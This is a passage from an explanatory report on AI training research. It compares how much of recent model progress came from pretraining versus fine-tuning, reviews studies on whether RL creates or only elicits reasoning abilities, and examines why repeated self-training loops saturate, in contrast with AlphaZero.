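Ivanov's finding that losses on code and on web text move together among open models counts against Ord's objection, though it can't rule out an unusual change at one company. Anthropic's figures are of limited help because Anthropic also tests on its own code, but they do show a milder pattern. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 with Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.250 with Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 with an unreleased model of November 2026, or about 0.043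 a year, roughly twice as fast. This comparison probably still exaggerates the speed-up, because the later model is dated before its release and the earlier one on its release date.

METR also judges that Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. One of METR's reasons, according to Techkoll, is that OpenAI's loss had been nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic did not. A general breakthrough in pretraining would probably have shown up more strongly at both companies.

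### Which developers, and when

Fine-tuning was OpenAI's main route to better models between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, if one includes the longer thinking that RL made useful. The evidence is strongest from GPT-4o to o3, a period for which both loss and scores are available. GPT-4.5 is the exception, and it scored below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The earlier step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was also different, since it lowered the loss by about 0.08, nearly three times the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

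Pretraining has clearly contributed more to OpenAI's progress since February 2026 than it did before. Outsiders cannot tell whether it now contributes more than fine-tuning, because OpenAI has not released two 2026 models with equal losses and different amounts of RL.

Anthropic's gains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet came almost entirely without a lower loss. Anthropic may have greatly increased its RL later than OpenAI did. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models were setting most of the records. Anthropic's scores didn't accelerate until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist asks why this later acceleration should need a new explanation, such as AI agents that help with research, if large-scale RL for reasoning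 could simply have reached Anthropic a year later. The timing suggests that RL was the cause, but scores alone can't show this, and Anthropic's loss was also falling over the same period.

In 2026 Anthropic seems to have used both routes, sometimes one after the other. 机器之心 gives loss and AECI for three versions of its Fable model:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
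| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two updates brought almost the same gain, 4.7 and 4.8 points, but the loss fell more than five times as far in the second. The first looks like the updates of 2024, with most of the improvement coming after pretraining. In the second, a better base model probably accounts for part of the gain, but apparently not all of it. An unreleased Anthropic model from August had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's, but scored 175.8, which is 3.6 points lower.

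Ivanov's 52% is the best available figure for open-weight models, and "about half" is a fair summary if that includes gains from longer thinking and distillation. Google has not published a comparable record of Gemini's losses, so no one can make the same calculation for it.

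## Whether fine-tuning creates new abilities or draws out old ones

Even if fine-tuning produced half of the recent gains, it could have given models few abilities that their base models lacked. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and an RL run raises this to 60%. The run may only have made an existing ability more reliable, which researchers call elicitation. Some researchers think RL can also create abilities, so that a model solves problems its base model could not solve at all.

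The two views predict different results for pass@k. In this example the base model's pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is more than 99%, so with enough attempts it catches up with the fine-tuned model. If its chance on each attempt were zero, its pass@k would stay at zero however large k became.

### What base models solve in many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University, provides the best-known evidence for elicitation. It compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after RL. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL versions did better with few attempts, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught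 up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
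|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 nearly tripled on new problems, while pass@256 fell by about 5 points. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once and its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

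The pattern did not hold on MATH500, where all six RL methods that Yue and colleagues tried had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model after 150 steps (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). These differences amount to a few problems out of 500, so they hardly count against the general finding, but they show that RL does not always reduce the number of solvable problems.

RL makes a model's answers less varied, but this explains only part of the fall in pass@256. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the RL models' sampling to match the base model's, the RL models still trailed at large k. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, a method called distillation, scored well above its base model at every k they tested, presumably because it had learned methods from a stronger teacher.

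### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach a right answer by luck, and more attempts make this more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared the Qwen2.5-32B base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL version of it, and used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge each solution's reasoning several times. The base model caught up when only the answer was checked, but the RL model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024 when the reasoning also had to be right. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because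 those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. RL made little difference on MATH500, where the base model already solved most problems within a few tries, and none on Minerva, whose questions differ considerably from the training problems.

Wen and colleagues show that RL should improve reasoning even when the verifier checks only the final answer, as long as sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10%. The average score is then 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. In the GRPO update, sound attempts get an average weight of (0.90 − 0.26) ÷ 0.44, or about +1.5, and faulty ones about −0.4. Faulty attempts that reach the right answer still get a positive weight, which may be why many right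 answers to easy training questions still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 steps of Wen and colleagues' own training run.

This objection weakens the AIME evidence for pure elicitation but doesn't eliminate it. Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem and checked solutions by hand. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and for 5 of 6 of the hardest AIME problems. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests. However, Wen and colleagues cite an RL model, AceReason-Nemotron, that kept its lead over its base model on a recent programming test. Both groups' results evidently depend on the model, the training and the test.

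### Longer runs and combined skills

ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged RL, argues that the runs behind the elicitation result may have been too short or too narrow to produce anything new. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, ProRL argues that long runs can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model does not solve even with extensive sampling. Wen and colleagues say that ProRL also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Both can happen in one run, since pass@k is averaged over a whole test and a model may become able to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others.

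In the table above, pass@256 fell as training went on, but the run kept reusing a small set of problems. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps over 2,000 problems amount to about 29 passes through the set. By the end, pass@1 was 42.5% on the training problems and 28.3% on new ones, so much of the later learning was specific to the training set. The fall in pass@256 is therefore weak evidence of what a long run on a large and varied supply of problems would do. The reward may matter too. Setlur and Kumar found that RL with only a right-or-wrong grade rarely solved problems that the base model had missed in many attempts, while rewards for individual steps raised pass@k and solved more of the hard problems.

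RL might also create an ability by combining skills that the base model already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented string functions with meaningless names, such as func_16, so that pretraining text could not contain the answers. They first taught a model what each function did, then hid the definitions and used RL on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle new combinations, including chains longer than any in training. The skill also carried over to a number puzzle called Countdown, provided the model already knew the puzzle's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains.

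The blog post *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that the pass@k gap between the models closed as k grew on problems with one function, as in the Tsinghua results, but stayed open on chains of three or more. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found only elicitation because they tested tasks that the base model could already do fairly well.

RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them; it needed at least some problems that used two. Experiments on mathematics problems fit this result. In *Composition-RL* (2026), the training tasks join two problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78.4% instead of 58.5%. *Compositional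 Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that training on separate skills may not be enough to teach a model to combine them, whereas training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. Some of these gains may only reflect better handling of long problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) warn in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse this with combining skills.

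Abdulsalam and colleagues also controlled the pretraining. They pretrained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "dff" with "b", and then used RL to teach it to reduce a long string to a single letter. The model had only 256 tokens per attempt, too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time, so it had to find shortcuts that did several steps at once. The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model solved problems of this kind within 16 attempts. Because the rules were fully known, the researchers could check that its shortcuts were valid.

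They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems in four groups of increasing difficulty, again within 16 attempts. Before RL, it rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly used a shortcut that training had never required.

This is the clearest evidence that RL can build a procedure the base model does not use. But the base model's score of zero depends on the token limit, and with more tokens it might have solved some of the same problems by applying one rule at a time. RL also built on pretraining, since the shortcuts never became common when the pretraining data contained few chains of consecutive reductions.

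In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) saw no new methods emerge after reinforcement learning (RL). They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic in a disguised number system, in which some problems are easier to solve forward from the start and others backward from the result. One copy of the model learned only the forward method, one learned only the backward method, and one learned both but chose between them at random. All three scored about 80% on short problems before RL. After RL on longer problems, the first copy leveled off at about 60% and the second at about 50%, while the third exceeded 95%. Most of the third copy's gain came from learning which method suited which problem.

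The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat longer chains of known steps as an improvement to an old method, while Abdulsalam and colleagues treat a shortcut through such a chain as a new strategy. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) found that RL on mathematics sharpened models' internal representations of a few concepts and left most nearly unchanged. This internal evidence doesn't settle the question, because a small internal change could support a new skill as well as an old one.

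### Pretraining and RL in chess

Nobody can check all of an ordinary language model's pretraining data. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written out as possible continuations, and then ran RL on puzzles. They rewarded a model only if it found every move of the solution.

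RL raised pass@1 at every model size tested. In the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, it also raised pass@16 sharply at first. In larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and extra pretraining often improved it more than RL did. On these results alone, RL seems to draw out old abilities in the larger models rather than create new ones.

The effect on individual moves was more mixed. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also strengthened some wrong ones. These gains and losses can cancel out in pass@16, so a flat curve doesn't mean that RL discovered nothing.

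Better pretraining helped RL twice over. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and it also went with faster improvement during RL. Shen and colleagues describe the early part of a run with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

R(C) = R_ref + B × log₁₀(C ÷ C_ref)

Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a fixed amount to the pass@1 score, and this gain grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern. These results agree with theoretical work, discussed in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), in which RL often needs a base model that already produces the desired behavior with reasonable frequency.

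Some extra compute may be better used for RL than for pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the optimal share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Once the base model was good enough, further pretraining helped less.

### An answer with a probability of one in a billion

A language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so almost no answer is strictly impossible. Suppose a base model has a 10⁻⁹ chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In a test with 1,024 attempts, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of solving the problem at least once, so the problem will almost certainly appear unsolvable.

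If a base model has a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a billion attempts would give it a 63% chance of solving it at least once. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 10 trillion tokens, about two-thirds as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Generating them with a model of V3's size would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. If a training run raises the chance per attempt to 50%, the same change can be described as eliciting an answer already in the base model's range or as creating an ability the base model lacked in practice. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* makes a similar point, that turning a success at pass@k into one at pass@1 is a considerable achievement if k is extremely large.

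Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose defining a model's abilities as what it can produce within a practical budget for sampling, search and training. They call this set the model's accessible support. Training that makes behavior within the set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. Whether training counts as elicitation or creation therefore depends on the budget. A behavior with a success rate of 10⁻⁴ is unlikely to appear in 100 attempts but almost certain to appear in 100,000.

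They borrow an equation from physics, where the free energy of a system balances its energy against its disorder. Many RL runs balance reward in a similar way against a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty, p the base model's probability for an answer y, and R the reward, the best possible result is

q(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(R/β)

Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and the base model is right with probability 10⁻⁹. With β = 0.1, the formula raises that probability to only 0.002%. With β = 0.05 it rises to 33%, and with β = 0.04 to 99%. A small change in the penalty can therefore produce what looks like a sudden new ability. In a real run, the formula overestimates the gains for rare answers because it leaves out the cold-start problem, the difficulty of finding a first success, which is the main obstacle at 10⁻⁹.

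Some rare answers are easier to reach than this suggests. Suppose a proof needs nine steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.1^9, or 10⁻⁹. If training on easier tasks raises the success rate on each step to 90%, that chance becomes 0.9^9, or 39%. An RL run could have practiced each step with ordinary groups of rollouts, since the model already succeeded 10% of the time. Li and Liu describe such answers as lying behind a barrier of unlikely intermediate steps. The string-function experiments suggest that the model would also need practice in joining steps, so it would help to include proofs of two or three steps in the training.

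Another way past the barrier is to start from someone else's solution. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, take an expert's solution and have the model repeatedly propose rewritten versions. They keep only versions that are still correct, and favor those that the base model itself would be more likely to write. After many rounds, the solution approaches one that the model might have produced by itself, and they then use it for ordinary SFT. In the ideal case the training examples follow

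p_C(x) = p(x) ÷ Z

for correct solutions x, and have probability zero otherwise. Z is the total probability that the base model gives to correct solutions. The distance between this distribution and the base model's own is −log₂ Z bits, which for Z = 10⁻⁹ is only about 30 bits. An expert's solution can easily supply that much information, while RL would need around a billion rollouts to come across its first success.

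Karan and colleagues report that SFT on such examples rivals RL and other common methods on science and mathematics, often with less forgetting, and that it does more than sharpen what the base model already did. If so, the usual view that RL discovers and SFT imitates is too simple. But the new information comes from the expert, so the result does not show that a model can find such solutions unaided.

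### Counting what a model absorbs

A different test measures how much information a model has to absorb from its training data. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) imagine two people who start with identical copies of a model. Both have the questions, but only the first has the answers. The first sends the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, and after each answer both update their copies in the same way. The more strongly the model expects an answer, the fewer bits it takes to send.

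The excess description length is the number of bits sent beyond what the fully trained model would have needed:

EDL = Σ (ℓ_i − L_test)

Here ℓ_i is the model's loss on answer i just before it trains on that answer, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new questions. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.2. The first improves steadily over 50 examples and then stops, so it absorbs about 45 bits. The second needs 10,000 examples and absorbs about 9,000 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the first probably needed only a hint, while the second had to learn the task.

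The measure also separates learning from memorizing. Random answers give an EDL near zero, because memorizing them doesn't help the model with new questions. One limit is that a model that is only learning the required answer format also shows a quick early gain, which matters for small training sets like LIMA's. The result also depends on the training method, and the definition applies to labeled examples, so it doesn't directly measure what a model learns from its own rollouts in RL. Donoway and colleagues care whether fine-tuning creates an ability or draws it out partly for safety reasons, since someone with little data and money may be able to draw out a dangerous ability that is already latent in a model.

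### The gain to expect from a short run

In the Tsinghua experiment, the model made about 230 attempts at each training problem, eight in each of 29 passes. The base model's pass@256 is therefore a fair estimate of how many of those problems the model could have solved at least once during training. If its success rate on a problem was 1%, it had about a 90% chance of producing at least one correct rollout to reinforce. At a success rate of 0.01%, that chance was only about 2%, unless practice on other problems raised the rate.

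This suggests a forecast that takes little compute. Before a short run, a developer can measure the base model's pass@k, with k close to the number of attempts the run will make per problem, and treat it as a rough upper limit on pass@1 afterward. Pass@1 will usually fall short of that limit. On the 821 new problems, it rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, which is 31% of the distance to the base model's pass@256. On MATH500, it rose from 34.5% to 76.3%, or 68% of the distance.

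Gains of this kind tend to come early. Wen and colleagues saw better reasoning on AIME problems within the first 20 steps of their run. In the string-rewriting experiment, shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 updates and became more common than single steps after about 12,500. The string-rewriting numbers come from a very small model and won't carry over directly, but the order makes sense because a model has to do the parts of a task reliably before it can often complete the whole task.

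A short fine-tuning run should therefore help most on tasks that the base model sometimes gets right. If the base model never succeeds in several hundred attempts, more of the same training probably won't help much. The developer then needs a better base model, solutions from an expert or a stronger model, or a series of easier tasks that lead up to the hard one.

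## Repeated fine-tuning on a model's own checked answers

After one short run, a model gets more problems right, so it can write better training examples for the next run. A developer can turn this into a loop:

1. Sample m answers from the current model for each problem in a training set.
2. Check every answer with a verifier and keep those it accepts.
3. Fine-tune on the accepted answers with the ordinary SFT loss.
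4. Go back to step 1 with the fine-tuned model.

Repeated SFT on a model's own successful rollouts tends to work less well than RL, but it needs only ordinary software for sampling and SFT because it collects one large batch of answers per round. The verifier has to be something other than the model, because a model that grades itself may reinforce its own mistakes.

### Why one ideal round would be enough

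Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, show that each round moves the model toward

p_new(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) × p_old(y | x)

where r is the score of answer y to problem x. Suppose a model writes one correct solution to a problem 6% of the time, a different correct solution 2% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the ideal update raises the two solutions to 75% and 25% and removes the wrong answers. A second round would change nothing. This is the same target that Karan and colleagues used for their training examples.

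*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that with unlimited samples and a perfect fit, a single round would bring every problem the model can ever solve to a 100% success rate, however weak the model was at the start. Real loops improve more slowly because they draw few samples and fit them imperfectly. Later rounds can still help, because practice on some problems raises the success rate on others. The model may then solve training problems it missed completely in the first round, and it may generalize better to new ones.

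If answers can earn partial credit, then in the ideal case an answer's probability after t rounds is proportional to its starting probability times r^t, where r is its score. Each round therefore doubles the odds of an answer that scores 1 relative to one that scores 0.5. This effect is absent in most of the experiments below, which use pass-or-fail scores.

### How a better model supplies more data

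A problem supplies training examples only if at least one of its m samples is correct, and the pass@k formula gives the probability of this. With 16 samples, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of yielding a correct answer. At a success rate of 5%, the chance is 56%. A round that raises 1,000 problems from 1% to 5% therefore increases the number that supply training examples from about 150 to 560. The effect shrinks as the model improves, because at a success rate of 20%, 97% of problems already yield a correct answer and further progress adds few new ones.

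If a model's success rate on each problem is 0.1%, only 1.6% of the problems yield a correct answer. In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) estimate that RL may need 10,000 or more rollouts to get a stable gradient from such a problem. They treat problems with a success rate below 5% as unsolvable for the moment and add several outside solutions to each, some from the stronger model QwQ-32B, before running RL. This raised a half-billion-parameter model's score on held-out combinatorics and probability problems from 2.6% to 14.2%, compared with 3.5% for RL without the added solutions. The method is partly distillation, because the model did not find the added solutions itself.

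Taking more samples per problem also skews the data toward easy problems. In 32 attempts, a model produces about 29 correct solutions to a problem it solves 90% of the time, but an average of 0.3 correct solutions to a problem it solves 1% of the time. Singh and colleagues therefore kept at most ten solutions per problem.

### The first loops: STaR and ReST-EM

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early version of the loop around GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, had the model write out its reasoning for each training question, and kept the reasoning that led to right answers. In each round, they fine-tuned the original GPT-J rather than the latest version, to limit overfitting.

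The basic loop stopped improving when the model solved no new training problems. To get further, Zelikman and colleagues used a method they call rationalization. They gave the model the right answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. At first GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit additions. One round with hints raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model solved 89.5% of sums with one to five digits. Without hints, it did badly on sums of a given length until it could do those one digit shorter.

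Results on other tasks varied. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it rose from 3.1% to 10.1% after 36 rounds, and hints added only 0.6 points. These rounds are hard to compare with rounds elsewhere because the first had only 40 gradient steps and each later round had about 20% more than the one before, up to a cap.

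Multiple-choice questions also weaken the filter. If a model reasons soundly to the right answer on 30% of questions and guesses among five options on the rest, it gets 44% right, and nearly a third of the accepted examples contain bad reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more randomly made the trained models worse because it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. The loop also needs a model that beats chance at the start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition.

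Singh and colleagues tested the loop, which they called ReST-EM, on larger models from Google's PaLM 2 family. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems from the APPS dataset. On MATH, the largest model reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third.

They also tested whether multiple rounds were necessary by drawing three times as many solutions from the original model and training on them once. This gave 40.3%, 1.6 points below the result from multiple rounds. The difference is small, and in a related experiment they saw unexplained variation that they lacked the resources to measure with repeated runs.

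On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and accuracy fell in the second. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily in both domains, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has about a third as many problems. Restarting each round from the original model made little difference on APPS but improved results on HumanEval, another programming test.

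### When the gains stop

In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of data fixed so that a growing training set could not explain later gains. In each round, the latest model wrote ten solutions to every training problem. The researchers discarded the wrong ones and fine-tuned the model for one pass on 2,000 correct solutions to different GSM8K problems, or 1,000 for the programming test CodeContests. The next round replaced all of these examples with new ones.

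The table gives pass@1 after each round, along with results from Liu and colleagues on GSM8K and the easy part of the DeepMind Mathematics dataset.

| Model and test | Source | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, GSM8K | Costello and colleagues | 41.9% | 52.5% | 56.0% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, GSM8K | Costello and colleagues | 66.4% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | not run |
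| Gemma2-9B, CodeContests | Costello and colleagues | 5.1% | 7.3% | 7.6% | 7.9% | not run |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | Liu and colleagues | 6.1% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% | not run |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Liu and colleagues | 27.5% | 28.7% | 29.8% | 30.7% | not run |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DeepMind Mathematics | Liu and colleagues | 37.0% | 46.0% | 51.0% | 54.4% | not run |
| Qwen3-32B, DeepMind Mathematics | Liu and colleagues | 97.9% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.7% | not run |

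The two groups clearly tested GSM8K differently, since the newer Qwen3-8B starts far below both Gemma models. Only the changes within a row are meaningful.

Gemma2-2B gained 10.6 points in the first round, 3.5 in the second and 1.6 in the next two together. The larger Gemma model gained 14.7 of its total 16.0 points in the first round. The test had 500 questions, so a gain of 0.7 points amounts to only three or four questions. Gemma2-2B's pass@20 rose from 76.0% to 83.0% in the first round and then stayed there, which suggests that the later rounds mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

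Checking the answers accounts for about 7 points of the first gain in pass@1. The other 3 points appeared even when Costello and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on 2,000 unfiltered solutions, which raised pass@1 to 45.1% but lowered pass@20 to 71.6%. Those 3 points may come largely from learning the format, because the test accepted an answer only in the exact format of the answer key.

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for five rounds. They compared SFT on correct answers with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of right and wrong answers, and with a mixture of the two. With all three methods, gains flattened or slightly reversed after four or five rounds. With SFT, Llama 2 7B gained 12.3 points on GSM8K after an initial round on the dataset's own solutions, but no model gained more than 2.4 points on a set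 of short programming tasks. The models' answers also became less varied, and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems fell while pass@1 rose.

Gains also stop when a program checks formal proofs, so wrong answers that pass the check can't fully explain why they stop. In *OptProver* (2026), a model trained on its own accepted proofs improved sharply in the first round and by less in each later one, as the remaining problems needed longer proofs. *ImProver 2* (2026) used a similar loop to make existing proofs shorter or more modular. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, then performance plateaued or regressed, apparently because the model had already learned the most common and useful ways to rewrite a proof.

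### A theory of why the loop saturates

Liu and colleagues derive a minimum score that the model should reach, with high probability, after the next round. Leaving out a small correction, it is

next score ≥ 1 − γ − K ÷ √(n × x)

Here x is the current pass@1, and n is the number of questions per round. γ is the small share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average, and K is a constant that is larger when training could produce more different models. With one sample per question, n × x is the expected number of correct answers, so the last term penalizes too little training data.

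Suppose, using invented numbers, that γ is 0.05 and K ÷ √n is 0.2. A model that starts at 20% is then guaranteed to score at least 50% after one round, 67% after two and 71% after three, where the guarantee levels off. The guarantee rises because each round yields more correct answers, which shrinks the penalty. But the penalty never disappears, because even a perfect model would collect only n correct answers from n questions.

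The guarantee also depends on the starting score. In this example, the formula guarantees improvement only for starting scores between about 5% and 71%. Four times as many questions would widen that range to between 1% and 84%. At 4%, the model collects so few correct answers that the formula guarantees nothing. At 80%, the guaranteed score after the next round is 73%, so a model that is already good may get worse, because the errors from fitting a limited sample outweigh the little left to learn.

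The formula guarantees only a minimum, so a real model could keep improving after that minimum levels off. The experiments make the theory convincing. Liu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to find the shortest path between two points in a network, on tasks where its starting accuracy ranged from 6% to 78%. On the easiest tasks its accuracy declined, and on the hardest it became unstable and sometimes collapsed. On the tasks in between it improved, but often more slowly after the second round, and it leveled off clearly below 100%.

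More data also helped, as predicted. With 600 GSM8K questions per round, Qwen3-8B fell from 27.5% to 23.5% over three rounds, while with 2,400 it rose to 30.7%. With up to 16 samples per question instead of one, it reached 30.4% after a single round, nearly matching three rounds with one sample per question. Extra samples can therefore replace some later rounds, as the ideal case suggests, though here the repeated rounds needed fewer samples per question.

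### Moving from easy problems to hard ones

As in an RL run, a developer can move on to harder problems as the model improves. GPT-J progressed in a similar way without a developer setting the order when it learned to add longer and longer numbers. Liu and colleagues compared an easy-to-hard curriculum with an equal mix of difficulties in every round.

The theory favors a curriculum when each level is moderately harder than the last. If the levels are almost alike, their order hardly matters. If the gap is too wide, the model finishes the easy level still unable to solve much of the next one, and the loop produces too few correct answers. A curriculum also needs enough questions. In the shortest-path experiments, it usually began to beat the mixture somewhere between 2,000 and 3,000 questions per round.

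Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on ten types of problem from DeepMind Mathematics and varied how strictly they separated the difficulty levels. On nine of the ten, the best schedule kept some mixing. For sums with several terms, a schedule that started with a round of 87% easy problems and shifted emphasis to medium and then hard ones beat the equal mixture by 17.1 points, compared with 10.6 points for complete separation. For finding the nearest whole-number root, complete separation was 6.6 points worse than the equal mixture.

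Most of the gains were much smaller than 17 points, and Liu and colleagues had already excluded problem types where the schedule made little difference.

### Why AlphaZero kept improving

DeepMind's game-playing programs took this kind of loop much further. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network for each game.

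The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. Before each move, a search explores many possible continuations, 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero. It favors moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions or that it has rarely tried. The share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's own. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result, z. Training then lowers the loss

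(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term, a sum over the possible moves a, is the SFT loss with the search as the teacher. The next games use the updated network, so the search improves too.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours and the shogi program Elmo in under two. After 700,000 updates, it played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. In its longest run, AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89 of 100 games against an earlier version that had learned partly from human play.

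One of the three conditions that made this possible was an exact verifier, since the rules of Go always determine who has won. Checking a language model's final number is a weaker test, because the model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

Self-play also gives a model an opponent that improves at the same rate. A model can outgrow a fixed set of mathematics problems, but in self-play both sides use the same network, so they stay evenly matched and the result of a game stays hard to predict. The games also supply new positions without anyone writing them.

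The last condition was a search that played better than the network being trained. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move and 5,185 with search, so it could keep learning from much stronger play. In STaR or ReST-EM, the filter can only select the best of what the model already writes, which gives a much weaker training signal once most of those answers are correct.

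OptProver's gains shrank from round to round even though it had an exact verifier, so an exact verifier alone is not enough to sustain gains. Harder problems can partly replace an improving opponent, and a developer can use more compute to search for solutions before training on them. Both are more difficult than in a board game, where a new game takes only computing time and the rules limit the moves to search.

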